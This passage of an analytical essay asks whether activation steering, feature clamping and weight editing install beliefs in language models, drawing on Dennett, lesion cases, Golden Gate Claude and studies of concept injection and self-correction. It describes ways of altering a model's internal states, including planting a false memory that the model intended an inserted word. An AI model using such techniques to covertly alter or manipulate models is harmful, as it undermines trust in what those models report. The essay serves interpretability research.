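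Like Mr. B., Golden Gate Claude had a sudden and consuming interest, which Anthropic also called an obsession. But Mr. B.'s interest showed up in situations where an interest in music normally would. He also still knew who he was, and there is no report that he claimed to be Johnny Cash, whereas Golden Gate Claude claimed to be the bridge.

### A staged diagnosis

*Interpreting LLMs by Anthropic*, from the Neuro AI Lab at the University of California, San Francisco, describes how a lab member collected some of Golden Gate Claude's replies and presented them to another model, Claude 3 Opus, as a neurologist's interview with a dementia patient. Opus reported confabulation (producing false memories and beliefs), perseveration (returning to the bridge after the subject had changed) and a lack of insight, along with fluent and grammatical speech. It suggested two forms of dementia.

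The exercise provides almost no evidence that the clamp resembled a brain disease. The lab member had picked the replies by hand, partly from examples that other people had posted online, and had told Opus that the patient had dementia. A model given odd answers and a diagnosis of dementia will naturally report symptoms of dementia. The disguise was also not very good, since Opus's report describes the patient as having trouble recognising "their own identity as an AI". Nobody compared the replies with those of the ordinary Sonnet, or of a model asked to play a bridge.

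Even a sound diagnosis would have been useful only if someone had used it to predict further replies. "Perseveration" does imply that the bridge will come up again, whatever the next question is. That is a better forecast than the one for the ordinary Sonnet, and it involves no beliefs or desires. "Confabulation" implies that the model will confidently give false answers, but not that it will claim to be a bridge.

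### How far the comparison with lesions goes

The comparison supports excusing folk psychology's failures when a predictor knows only what someone did to the hardware. Someone who knows only that an experimenter set feature number 31,164,353 to ten times its maximum is no better able to predict the result than someone who knows only that a surgeon removed the hippocampus. It also suggests that brain science and mechanistic accounts of language models deserve no credit for predicting effects that researchers learned about by observing the patient or the model.

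But experimenters usually know more about a feature than its number. They chose the bridge feature because it responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, much as Ramirez and colleagues chose cells because they had been active in room A. A labelled feature is therefore much more like those cells than like the hippocampus, and in the mice, a belief that the experimenters had chosen in advance predicted both freezing and avoidance. The comparison with lesions fits best when an experimenter ablates a component whose role nobody knows. For most steering experiments, it makes the predictor's task look harder than it is.

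The comparison also doesn't excuse a failed forecast once the predictor has a description of the altered mind. Suppose a visitor who hasn't heard about Molaison's operation spends a morning with him, goes out for lunch and expects him to recognise her when she returns. She will be wrong, for much the same reason as someone who predicts the clamped Sonnet's answers without knowing about the clamp. Her mistake doesn't discredit folk psychology, because one sentence about his memory would correct most of her later predictions. If a predictor has such a description and still fails, as may happen with a Capgras patient, then either the description or the method is at fault. Churchland was right that folk psychology does badly with some damaged brains, but it fails in particular cases, and people find those cases by making predictions.

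A defender of the intentional stance can therefore use the comparison to excuse a forecast made without knowing about the clamp. The comparison does not excuse every failed forecast under intervention, because we expect folk psychology to predict a patient's behavior again once we are told what has changed in their mind.

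## Whether steering a belief has the effects of holding it

Dennett judged whether Tom had acquired the belief that he had a brother in Cleveland by how Tom answered further questions. Experimenters can question a steered language model in a similar way. If steering has changed what the model believes, the change should combine with evidence, influence the model's decisions and fit with its other beliefs. The model might also notice the mistake and reject the idea, as Tom did in one version of the story.

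### Steering as a head start

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, propose that the examples in a prompt are evidence for an idea, and that steering changes how likely the model takes the idea to be before it sees any of them. On this account, steering works like an initial suspicion. Someone who already suspects a colleague of lying needs less evidence to be convinced than someone who trusts him.

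The test used five personality questionnaires, covering psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the view that life has no meaning. Each has 1,000 statements, and the model answers yes or no to whether it would say each one. Models normally give few of the answers that a person with the trait or view would give. But if the prompt contains many questions already answered as that person would answer them, the model begins to answer new ones the same way. The change is slow at first, then rapid, and then levels off.

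Their mathematics starts from Bayes' rule. Let c be the idea that the answers in this conversation follow the persona (the kind of person the questionnaire describes), and c′ the idea that they don't. The odds of c are its probability divided by the probability of c′, so a probability of 20 per cent means odds of 1 to 4. A rational agent who sees some evidence multiplies its odds by the ratio of two probabilities, the probability of that evidence if c is true and its probability if c′ is true. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition:

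log odds after the prompt = log odds before the prompt + weight of the evidence

Earlier researchers had found that later examples add less than early ones, so Bigelow and colleagues model the weight of the evidence from N examples as γN^(1−α) rather than as proportional to N. Here γ sets how much the examples count, and α sets how quickly their value declines.

For steering, they assume that the model represents the concept along one direction, and that a simple classifier could work out the model's belief from the amount of that direction in its activity. Adding the direction with strength m then raises the log odds by the same amount, a·m, whatever the prompt contains. With b for the log odds when there are no examples and no steering, the whole equation is:

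log odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

The logistic function turns the result into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−log odds))

In an invented case, a = 1, b = −4, γ = 0.5 and α = 0.5. N^0.5 is the square root of N, so 16 examples add 0.5 × 4 = 2 to the log odds. Without steering, the log odds are −4 + 2 = −2, and the model gives the persona's answer 12 per cent of the time. The crossover is the number of examples at which the log odds are zero, so that the persona's answer has a 50 per cent chance.

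| Steering strength | No examples | 16 examples | 36 examples | 64 examples | Crossover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 64 |
| 1 | 5% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 36 |
| 2 | 12% | 50% | 73% | 88% | 16 |

Here, one unit of steering has the same effect as 28 additional examples between the first and second rows, and as 20 between the second and third. It also changes the probability much more when the model is nearly undecided. The first unit raises the probability from 2 to 5 per cent with no examples, but from 27 to 50 per cent with 36 examples.

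Bigelow and colleagues fitted a, b, γ and α separately for each model and questionnaire. They used 29 steering strengths and 25 prompt lengths, from 0 to 128 examples, and averaged the model's answers over 100 random sets of examples for each combination. To test the equation, they set aside the results for two or three neighbouring strengths, fitted the four numbers to the rest, and predicted the missing results. For Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, the correlation between predicted and actual probabilities was 0.98, averaged over the five questionnaires, and the correlation for the crossover points was 0.97. Two other small models did about as well overall, though the crossover correlation for one, Qwen-2.5-7B, was lower, at 0.91. For a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, the overall correlation was also 0.98.

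These are very good predictions from four numbers, but the test is easier than it may sound. The equation predicts answers at new steering strengths after its four numbers have been fitted to other results from the same questionnaire, and most of the new strengths lie between the old ones. Nobody tested it on a persona it had not been fitted to. The models also reached nearly 100 per cent after relatively few examples, so a curve that fits this long plateau will have a high correlation even if it is somewhat wrong elsewhere. The crossover points are a harder test, because the answers change fastest there.

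The equation also held only for a limited range of steering strengths, between −3 and 3 on three of the questionnaires in Llama-3.1-8B and between −1.5 and 1.5 on the other two. With much stronger steering, the model's answers drifted towards chance (50 per cent), even after many examples. In at least one other model, Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect. Where steering did work, it typically worked in one or a few layers. The equation describes averages, not single conversations, and covers only concepts with two sides, such as having or lacking a trait.

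### What the equation calls a belief

Bigelow and colleagues assume that the probability of the persona's answer is the model's belief in the concept, and they don't measure the belief separately from the behaviour it is meant to explain. Attributing this belief is less empty than crediting a lectern with a desire to stay put, because the attribution has to predict answers at new steering strengths and could get them wrong. But when a model answers like someone who thinks life has no meaning, the belief attributed to it is that such answers are the ones to give here. An actor has that sort of belief about his character's lines without sharing the character's opinions.

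The equation also has no term for desire. Someone who believes that rain is coming takes an umbrella only if she wants to stay dry, so what a belief makes her do depends on what she wants. An experimenter could test whether the effects of steering depend on the model's goal in the same way by keeping the steering fixed and changing the task. Suppose the steered model has to guess how a cheerful friend would fill in the questionnaire. If it has come to believe that life has no meaning, it should still predict cheerful answers for the friend, but if steering has only made gloomy answers more likely, those predictions will be gloomy too.

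A sceptic can also derive the equation without mentioning belief. The prompt and the steering both push the model towards certain answers, and the two pushes add up before the logistic function turns the total into a probability. The steering term, a·m, comes from a mechanistic assumption about how the model encodes concepts, so the equation's success can't be credited to the intentional stance alone. Someone taking the stance could have predicted, without knowing anything about directions or layers, that a model that already leaned towards a belief would need fewer examples, but they would have needed the fitted numbers to say how many fewer.

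The steered model does fairly well compared with Tom. He repeated one sentence about his brother, whereas the model gives the persona's answers to many different statements. It also isn't just saying yes more often, because the persona's answer to half of the statements is no. However, all the statements in a questionnaire concern the same trait, and the experimenters made the steering direction from contrasting answers to such questions. Tom's friend asked him about other things, but nobody did this with the model, so it is unclear whether the change extends to its other beliefs.

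The same study comes closest to testing installed desires. In further experiments, Bigelow and colleagues used questionnaires about an interest in music, an interest in science and a desire to create allies. Even without steering, models already tend to answer as if they had these traits, and the equation predicted the results less well, with a correlation of 0.87. Steering could still raise or lower the model's agreement with statements that a person with the interest would make. But a questionnaire can't show whether the steered model would choose music over something else if it had the choice, whereas Mr. B., whose electrodes apparently gave him a love of Johnny Cash, bought the records and played them.

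### From the belief to the decision

A belief should affect what an agent decides, and the results of two studies from 2026 seem to conflict on whether steering can affect a language model's decisions in this way. In one, amplifying a belief that the model had not acted on shifted its decisions towards that belief in 67 to 85 per cent of cases. In the other, targeted steering produced the intended action in 3.6 per cent of cases, the same rate as steering in a random direction.

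The higher figures come from Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*. They gave two models, Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-27B, questions with two competing answers. In one example, the prompt includes the claim that George Auriol worked in London, followed by a question about where he worked. The model can answer London, based on the prompt, or Paris, the correct answer, based on its training. A harder task is to identify whom a pronoun refers to, as in "Gary envied Bill because he was rich."

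To measure how strongly each answer was present in the model's activity, they copied the activity from one point in its reasoning into a separate run of the same model, where it replaced the last word of a sentence that began by promising to tell the user about something. If the model went on to write about London, they counted London as present at that point in the reasoning. They averaged over many such points and called the result the dominance of the belief. Dominance varied sensibly with the prompt, as the false answer was more dominant when the prompt attributed it to the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* than to an anonymous post on Reddit.

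For the intervention, they looked for a point where the answer the model later rejected was present and the answer it later chose was absent. They took the activity from that point and added it back at every tenth token until just before the final answer. They counted an intervention as a success if it moved the model's preference between the two answers in the intended direction by any amount, even if the model's answer stayed the same. Suppose the log odds favour Paris by 4 before the intervention and by 3 after it. If London is the only alternative, the probability of Paris falls from 98 to 95 per cent. This counts as a success, although the model will almost certainly still answer Paris.

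Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues compare their success rates with the 50 per cent they would expect by chance, which may be too low a baseline. They always amplified the answer that the model had not chosen, so any disturbance that weakened the model's preference would count as a success. Adding a random vector of the same size would show how much of the effect comes from disturbance alone. The figures are still good evidence that the intervention affected the decision, but weaker evidence that it did so by strengthening a particular belief.

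The lower figure comes from *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, by Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026). They had gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, move through a small text maze, where it had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal by moving left, right, up or down. It reasoned in writing before each move, often at length. The experimenters added a direction associated with one of the four moves to the model's internal activity on the last dozen or so tokens of reasoning before they made it answer. The intervention counted as a success only if that move became the model's first choice.

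| | Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues | Okcu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What they added | Activity in which the rejected answer was present | A direction associated with one of four moves |
| Where they added it | Every tenth token, up to the answer | The last 12 or fewer tokens before the answer |
| What counted as success | Any shift towards the intended answer | The intended move became the first choice |
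| What they compared it with | 50 per cent | A random direction of the same length |
| Success rate | 66.7 to 85.4 per cent | 3.6 per cent, the same as the random direction |

The two results are therefore compatible. Okcu and colleagues set a much higher standard for success and used a better comparison. They also didn't try to change a belief, since a direction associated with moving left is more like an impulse to go left than a belief that the key is there. In terms of Dennett's story, the surgeon seems to have inserted no belief. Someone who attributes beliefs and desires to the model would not expect such an impulse to have much effect, because the model could still use all the written reasoning in favour of another move.

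Larger edits had more effect. When Okcu and colleagues replaced the whole state of those last tokens with the state from a run in which the model preferred another move, it switched to that move in 20.8 per cent of cases. Changing the text had a much larger effect. They added a sentence to the model's reasoning in which it appeared to double-check the grid and conclude that its second choice was correct. The model switched every time if it had given its original move a probability below 70 per cent, and in 62.5 per cent of cases if that probability was 95 per cent or more. A neutral sentence of similar form changed its preference in under 10 per cent of cases. The intentional stance easily predicts this pattern, since an agent that trusts its own notes should act on them, and should be harder to sway when it is already confident.

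The maze experiments also show that, even without intervention, it is risky to assume that a model acts on what it believes. In three cases, the model walked into a wall although it correctly said that the way was blocked when asked separately about the same grid. In the runs that also tracked its reports about the grid, the model changed its preferred move 682 times while reasoning, but any report changed between right and wrong in only 14 of these cases. Three wall collisions are very few, and the model may have worked out that the way was blocked only when asked. But if an ordinary belief sometimes fails to guide this model's actions, a belief installed by steering can't be expected to do so more reliably. A fair test would compare a steered model with one that acquired the same belief by reading it.

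### Effects on other beliefs

A new belief should also weaken the beliefs that conflict with it. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues report a simple effect of this kind in a second experiment. They showed each model 30 questions, each labelled 1, 2 or 3 for how dominant one of the two answers had been in the model's activity. They told the model that the label was a score for its "brain" activation, but not what the score measured. The model then had to label new questions, where guessing would be right a third of the time. The models labelled 42 to 54 per cent of the factual questions correctly, but Llama did no better than guessing on the pronoun questions.

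The experimenters then added activity containing the false answer without changing the text of the question. The share of cases in which Gemma gave the false answer the highest label rose from 17 to 47 per cent, and the share in which it gave the true answer the lowest label rose from 48 to 58 per cent. Llama showed the same pattern, with its lowest labels for the true answer rising from 23 to 73 per cent. So an edit that strengthened London also changed how the models rated Paris, as we would expect if they treated the two as rivals.

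This is more than an assent-inducing tumour would do, but much less than inventing Alfonso the taxi driver. Both competing answers were already present in the model's activity before anyone intervened, so strengthening one may simply suppress the other. On the pronoun task, the edit had less consistent effects in Gemma and none in Llama. A model that believed George Auriol worked in London should also have beliefs about which country he worked in and whether he needed to speak English there. Asking about these would replicate the interview with Tom much more closely.

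### Catching the intrusion

We can test whether a model can catch itself as Tom did by warning it that somebody may interfere with its activity and asking whether anybody has. Lindsey (2026) did this with several of Anthropic's Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. The paper used activation steering with a direction for a known concept, which Lindsey calls concept injection.

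To get a direction for the word "dust", Lindsey recorded the model's activity as it prepared to answer a request to talk about dust, and subtracted the average activity for other words. Lindsey then gave the model an explanation of the experiment and asked whether it detected an injected thought, while adding the direction to its activity. To pass, the model had to answer yes, name the right concept, and report the injected thought before mentioning the concept. The order matters because a model that has already written about dust could infer from its own words that something is wrong.

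At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 passed in about 20 per cent of trials. None of the standard Claude models gave a false alarm in 100 trials without an injection. The injections might have made the model more inclined to say yes to anything, so Lindsey also tried them with unrelated questions to which the right answer was no, and found no increase in yes answers. The model might also have claimed to detect a thought because this let it talk about the concept. But when a different version of the question let it talk about any concept, whatever it had detected, it still passed in 18 per cent of trials.

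A model that reports an injected thought about dust behaves rather like Tom catching himself, except that Tom rejects the claim that he has a brother, whereas "dust" can't be true or false. The experiment therefore tests whether a model can notice that some of its activity is out of place, not whether it would reject a false belief. The result also depends on warning the model beforehand. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, just 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the injected concept.

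The failures look more like Dennett's other cases. When "ocean" was injected, the model said that it detected no injected thought and then remarked that the ocean was calm. It drew no conclusion from the word, much as Tom drew none from his sentence about a brother. Stronger injections could make the model lose track of what it was. After an injection of "vegetables", it said that fruits and vegetables were good for it, which recalls Golden Gate Claude. Even stronger injections often garbled the output.

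In another experiment, Lindsey injected a concept while the model was reading an unrelated sentence. All the models could copy out the sentence and also name the concept when asked what they had been thinking about, at rates well above chance. The models seem to keep the injected concept at least partly separate from what the user wrote, which makes it hard to treat the concept as a false perception, like Dennett's hallucinated snake.

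### Recovering in the middle of an answer

Tom corrects himself without anyone warning him about surgeons, and one large model occasionally does something similar. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain ordinary things, such as how to calculate a probability, while steering them towards an unrelated topic. In one case, Llama-3.3-70B was steered towards positions of the human body and began by explaining probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying down. Although the steering continued throughout, the model then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a much better explanation, with a stray reference to a law of optics.

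Such recoveries are rare. Llama-3.3-70B started again in 7.4 per cent of nearly 5,000 answers, and the last attempt was better than the first in about half of these, or 3.8 per cent of all answers. The four smaller models recovered in under 1 per cent of answers. None of the models started again in 7,892 answers without steering, so steering caused the restarts. These figures count only explicit recoveries, and a model may also drift back to the topic without an explicit restart.

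Someone taking the intentional stance would predict that an assistant that wants to answer the question, and sees that it has been writing about something else, will correct itself. When the model recovers, it does so in the way predicted, but it recovers far less often than predicted. Part of the reason may be that steering interferes with the correction. McKenzie and colleagues gave the off-topic openings to an unsteered copy of the model, as if it had written them itself. The unsteered copy started again in 7 to 13.5 per cent of cases, and about 95 per cent of its corrections worked. In a matched comparison, the steered model started again in only 2 to 3 per cent of cases, and about half of its corrections worked. Even without steering, the model usually continued the off-topic answer.

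The unsteered copy had no steering to detect, so reading the off-topic text was enough to make it start again. We can describe this as the model noticing its mistake, as a speaker might on hearing himself say something absurd. But this differs from Lindsey's best cases, in which the model reported an intrusion before writing anything about it.

It is harder to explain why the model stays on topic after correcting itself while the steering is still on. McKenzie and colleagues looked at 447 recoveries and scored only what the model wrote after the correction. Under steering, answers started from scratch scored 8.7, and continuations of an on-topic passage written by an unsteered copy scored 30.4. The text the model had written after correcting itself scored 54.5. Having relevant text to continue from accounts for roughly half of the improvement. The rest might come from the wording of the correction,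 from an internal process that resists steering, or from both. Selection may also explain part of the improvement, because the highest score comes from answers in which the model had recovered, while the other two come from new attempts.

When the prompt told Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself wandering, the model restarted in 31.7 per cent of answers instead of 7.4, and recovered in 14.8 per cent instead of 3.8. The effect was larger in larger models. Anyone who assumes the model wants to do what the user asks would have predicted an increase, without knowing which feature the experimenters were steering. McKenzie and colleagues caution that the request may only have made the model more likely to produce phrases such as "wait". The proportion of restarts that improved the answer stayed about the same, which fits that explanation, but the model may also have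 checked itself more often without getting better at correcting its mistakes.

### Taking responsibility for a word

The closest result to an installed belief concerns a model's view of its own past behavior. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into Opus 4.1's side of a conversation, at a point where it made no sense. On the next turn, the model described the word as an accident. Lindsey then repeated the conversation but injected the concept of bread into the model's activity just before the inserted word, and the model accepted the word as something it had meant to say. The effect was strongest in Opus 4 and 4.1 and weaker in some other models.

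Here we can state the edited model's false belief fairly exactly: that it meant to say "bread". Attributing this belief also predicts the right behaviour. A person who finds an odd word in her notes will call it a slip unless she remembers having it in mind when she wrote it. The injection seems to act as a false memory of having had the word in mind, much as the light did for the mice that came to fear a harmless room. It also changes the model's answer to a different question, whether it was responsible for the word, rather than only making it talk more about bread. This makes the model more like the patient who invents Alfonso than the one who repeats a sentence he can't support.

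Lindsey's explanation is that the model uses its earlier activity to judge whether it intended the word. But the injection may instead have made bread seem relevant to the conversation, so that the word no longer looked like a mistake. An experimenter could test this by having another speaker say "bread" at the same point and asking the model whether that was a slip. If the injection made the word seem relevant, the model should answer that it wasn't a slip. If the injection gave the model a false memory of its own intention, the model should call the word deliberate only when it appears to have said the word itself.

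## How well mechanistic accounts predict the same interventions

Researchers who can turn a feature up may not be able to predict what will happen when they do. People can produce an effect without expecting it, as Henry Molaison's surgeon did, and they can explain an effect afterwards that they could not have predicted. Producing a striking effect or explaining it well afterwards therefore doesn't support the claim that mechanistic accounts predict the effects of interventions better than the intentional stance does.

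Templeton and colleagues found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to errors in computer code. When they gave the model a correct program and clamped the feature at three times its maximum, the model wrote an error message for a fault that wasn't there. When they gave it a faulty program and clamped the feature at minus five times its maximum, it gave the output that the program would have produced without the fault. Anybody who knew what the feature responded to could have predicted both results. The researchers then added a symbol to the end of the prompt to mark a new line of code, and the model rewrote the faulty program correctly. They call this surprising, so they evidently hadn't predicted it, though they could suggest why it happened and say it depended on the details of the prompt.

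### What the label contributes

The prediction that Golden Gate Claude would talk about the bridge was a real forecast, and it was correct. Templeton and colleagues had labelled the feature by looking at what activated it, then clamped it in conversations where it was inactive, so the label could easily have been a poor guide to the clamp's effect.

But this forecast relies on the label "Golden Gate Bridge", which describes the feature's content. The feature's number alone would not have supported it. A predictor without the label could work out which words the feature's direction makes more likely, but she would then be learning its content another way. The forecast therefore depends partly on a statement of what an internal state is about, and people make the same sort of statement when they attribute beliefs.

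The label doesn't imply that the model will claim to *be* the bridge. Templeton and colleagues report that claim as an observation, and no published prediction of it from before the experiment has been found. The public version may not have made the claim consistently. In *golden gate claude, round 1*, an unverified transcript that a user posted online, the model is asked who it is and answers that it is Claude, that the bridge particularly fascinates it, and that it has no physical form. If the transcript is genuine, a good forecaster would have had to predict when the model would claim to be the bridge, as well as that it sometimes would.

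Labels can also be inaccurate. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a reader's notes on the research, objects that the bridge feature is usually active on text unrelated to the bridge. Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, score about a thousand of the feature's activations for how well the text matched the label. The strong activations matched well and the weak ones less well. This gives some reason to trust the label when the feature is clamped to a strong value, but not when the value is as extreme as the one used for the bridge.

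Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), which covers 29 of Sonnet's features related to social bias and politics, concludes that the contexts in which a feature is active need not match its effect on the output. A label that describes those contexts well may therefore predict the effect poorly. Turning up a feature for opposition to abortion raised the model's choice of anti-abortion answers by 50 per cent, as its label suggests, but also raised its choice of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 per cent. A feature for immigration itself changed the choice of anti-immigration answers by only 3.9 per cent. Turning up a feature for discussions of gender bias raised the model's gender bias score by 10 per cent and its age bias score by 13 per cent.

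A narrow reading of the abortion label would not have predicted the effect on immigration. Treating the steered model as a person strongly opposed to abortion might have, since Americans with that view are also more likely to want less immigration. This explanation is made in hindsight, and it doesn't account for the age bias result. Still, it suggests that attributing political beliefs to a model can provide information that a topic label lacks.

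### Forecasting whether steering will work

Steering sometimes has the opposite of the intended effect. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested steering on 40 sets of questions with two chat models. Each question had two possible answers, one of which showed the trait they were steering towards. They measured how the model's preference for that answer changed as they raised the steering strength. On several sets, steering weakened that preference for almost half of the questions.

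The effect also depended on whether the answer that showed the trait was labeled A or B, even though the researchers had balanced the letters when they made the steering directions. This makes it harder to say that steering gave the model a new desire, because a person who comes to prefer immediate rewards will prefer them whichever letter they are listed under.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, confirmed that steering varies in its effect and often backfires, whichever of seven kinds of prompt they used to make the direction. They made each direction by averaging the differences between paired examples with and without the behaviour. Steering worked better when those differences pointed the same way, which researchers can check before they steer.

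Suppose two pairs of examples give the differences (3, 1) and (3, −1). Their average, which sets the steering direction, is (3, 0). The cosine of the angle between each difference and the average is 3/√10, or about 0.95, where 1 means the same direction. If the differences are instead (3, 4) and (3, −4), the steering direction is the same, but the cosine is only 3/5, or 0.6, so it represents these examples much less well. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis covering 36 sets of questions, Braun (2026) concludes that steering is unreliable when no single straight direction represents the behaviour well.

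Researchers have since tried to forecast the results of steering more directly:

- Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, takes the model's unfinished state at each layer and applies the step that normally turns the final state into a word. The measure is how often this already gives the right word, such as "France" after "Paris is the capital of".
- Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, start steering, compare the model's activity with and without it over the first few tokens, and forecast how the full answer will turn out.
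- Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, uses statistics about a feature, such as how close its direction is to those of other features, to forecast whether steering with it will have consistent effects and leave other features alone.

| | What they forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Billa | How strongly steering can favour a chosen word | Rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models |
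| Fan and colleagues | Whether steering has too little effect, works, or spoils the answer | Score of about 0.7 on new concepts, where 1 is perfect |
| Duan | Whether a feature's effects are consistent and contained | Better choice of features on both counts in one model, and on one count in three others |

These are genuine forecasts, and some are good. Billa's measure was about 0.7 for continents in Llama-8B, where steering raised the probability of the chosen word by 77 percentage points. For concepts related to odd and even numbers, it was below 0.05, and steering typically changed the probability by less than one percentage point. The measure also helps in choosing which layer to steer. In one small model, steering at a late layer chosen using the measure changed answers from London to Paris, while steering at the middle layer, a common default, had no effect.

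However, the good correlations come from closely matched sets of questions with one-word answers. Across five more varied sets, the correlation was 0.18, which could easily be due to chance. Duan's most useful statistics also differed between models, so a forecaster has to steer some features in each new model to learn which statistics to trust.

Fan and colleagues had a harder task because they steered towards 150 varied concepts, from using emojis to speaking as a caring friend. Averaged over all strengths, steering succeeded in only 11 to 23 per cent of cases, depending on the model and method. Their classifier identified 87 to 93 per cent of the answers that steering would spoil, but it misclassified 20 to 37 per cent of the successes as cases of too little steering.

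All three methods start from a target already chosen or a feature already found. They forecast how well an intervention will work, or how untidy it will be, but not what the model will say. Applied to Sonnet, they might have shown that the bridge feature was good for steering, but not that the model would claim to be a bridge when asked about its physical form.

### Activity outside its normal range

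Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) also suggest a mechanistic explanation, in *Why Steering Works*, of why strong steering spoils answers. It pushes activity outside the range that training has made typical, which is the only range the model's later layers can reliably handle. As they raised the strength, the model's preference for the target concept at first rose in a straight line on the log-odds scale, as in Bigelow and colleagues' equation, then levelled off. Meanwhile, the model became less able to write a coherent answer. They proposed the explanation after seeing these curves and then fitted its formulas to them, so a good fit is weaker evidence than a successful forecast would be.

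If leaving the normal range causes the damage, moving the activity back should repair some of it. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) tested this by training a second network on a model's ordinary activity and using it to move steered states back towards the normal range. The model could then express the steered concept more strongly with the same loss of fluency.

The range can also be curved, which makes steering in a straight line risky even at moderate strengths. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) describes experiments with questions such as what day comes four days after Monday. If we picture the days as points around a clock face, a straight line between two of them cuts across the middle, where there are no days. Steering along a curve fitted to the model's normal activity changed its answers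 in an orderly way, but steering in a straight line produced patterns of answers unlike its usual ones.

*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) describes a case that bears more directly on belief. The researchers took a model whose predictions formed a bell curve centred on 300 and steered it towards the state for 700. Halfway there, the predictions were centred on 500 as intended, but they were much more spread out than they should have been. Someone who said the model now believed the answer was about 500 would have been right about the estimate but overrated the model's confidence in it.

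Keeping steered activity at its normal size isn't a complete remedy. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) treats the direction of the activity separately from its size. At high steering strengths, letting the size grow modestly reduced perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is, by a factor of up to 1.8. So a forecaster can't predict when the answers will go wrong from the size of the activity alone.

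### When other parts compensate

Ablation looks like the easiest intervention to forecast, yet researchers often can't predict its effect by subtracting what the removed component contributed to the answer. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) showed why. When researchers knocked out one attention layer (a part of the model that moves information between tokens) while the model was recalling a fact, another attention layer increased its effect to compensate. Suppose one layer adds 4 to the score of the right answer and another adds 1. Removing the first should lower the score by 4, but if the second then adds 3, the score falls by only 2.

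In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated single attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer, and found such self-repair in several model families. The compensation was usually incomplete, but it varied a good deal between prompts and sometimes exceeded the loss.

Part of the compensation comes from a routine step near the end of the model that rescales its activity. In a simplified example, the final state (3, 4) has length 5, and rescaling it to length 1 gives (0.6, 0.8). If an ablation removes the 3, rescaling gives (0, 1). The second number rises from 0.8 to 1 even though no other component has changed what it does. A forecaster who knows the final state can calculate this part exactly. Small groups of neurons also contribute, but their effect on a new prompt is much harder to predict. No newer test of self-repair was found, so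 how strongly current models compensate is uncertain.

Because of self-repair, a model can still give the right answer after an ablation even if it was relying on the ablated component. Alice's second reason for going to the office creates the same problem for her beliefs.

### Finding a fact and changing it

To permanently change what a model knows, researchers edit its weights instead of its activity. They might choose which layer to edit by looking for the one that stores the fact, commonly with causal tracing. In causal tracing, researchers scramble the subject of a sentence, such as "the Eiffel Tower", and then restore the original activity at different layers to see which ones bring back the answer "Paris". According to *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), Hase and colleagues showed in 2023 that the layer this method finds is largely unrelated to the layer where editing works best. *KnowledgeDebugger*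 also reports that the traced layer can change with the wording. For three sentences about the Eiffel Tower, tracing found layers 12, 16 and 20.

A newer paper, *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), partly overturns this. It examines models that fill in missing tokens instead of writing strictly left to right. Tracing agreed almost perfectly with the best places to edit in one such model, LLaDA (rank correlation 0.98), but much less in another, Dream (0.33). Tracing can therefore be an excellent guide, but researchers may have to try many edits in a model to learn whether it is reliable there.

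Inferring where a behavior is located from a successful edit is also risky. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, looked for the best possible edit at a given place in a model and found that edits at random places could work as well as retraining the whole model. Making a model more truthful by editing one layer therefore doesn't show that its honesty is located in that layer.

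*Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) reports the most direct test of forecasting. The researchers used records of when human supervisors had stepped in to locate the computations behind an AI agent's failures. They then tried to predict whether editing those computations would work better than training the model to imitate good behaviour. They made predictions for ten outcomes across five families of models, and the results refuted two of their prediction rules. They could not determine beforehand which method would work better from any of the quick measurements they tried, and the result could change with the random seed even for a single model. Mechanistic forecasting failed here, but the failure is valuable evidence because the researchers made their predictions before they knew the results.

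### Running the model forward

Mechanistic researchers do have one way to forecast almost any effect, which is to try the intervention on a copy of the model first. They can specify the intervention exactly, down to the layer, the tokens and the strength. An Anthropic researcher could apply the bridge clamp to a copy of Sonnet, ask it about its physical form and read the answer. Given the same random choices, the original should give the same answer, apart from tiny numerical differences between computers. Neurologists could not have tested Mr. B.'s electrodes this way before switching them on.

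Running a copy of a steered model first is very useful to a developer deciding whether to release it. But it isn't a success for a mechanistic account, because it amounts to doing the experiment early, and an engineer who had no idea what any of Sonnet's features did could do it just as well. Dennett's Martian physicist, who calculates the motions of matter, is in much the same position.

A compact prediction uses far less information than the whole network contains, and a person can apply it to cases that nobody has run. Billa's measure gives such a prediction, since a researcher can calculate it without steering anything. Fan and colleagues' method is partly simulation, because it has to generate the first few steered tokens, but when they used it to search for a steering strength that worked, they succeeded about 98 per cent as often as an exhaustive search did while generating about 11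 per cent as much text.

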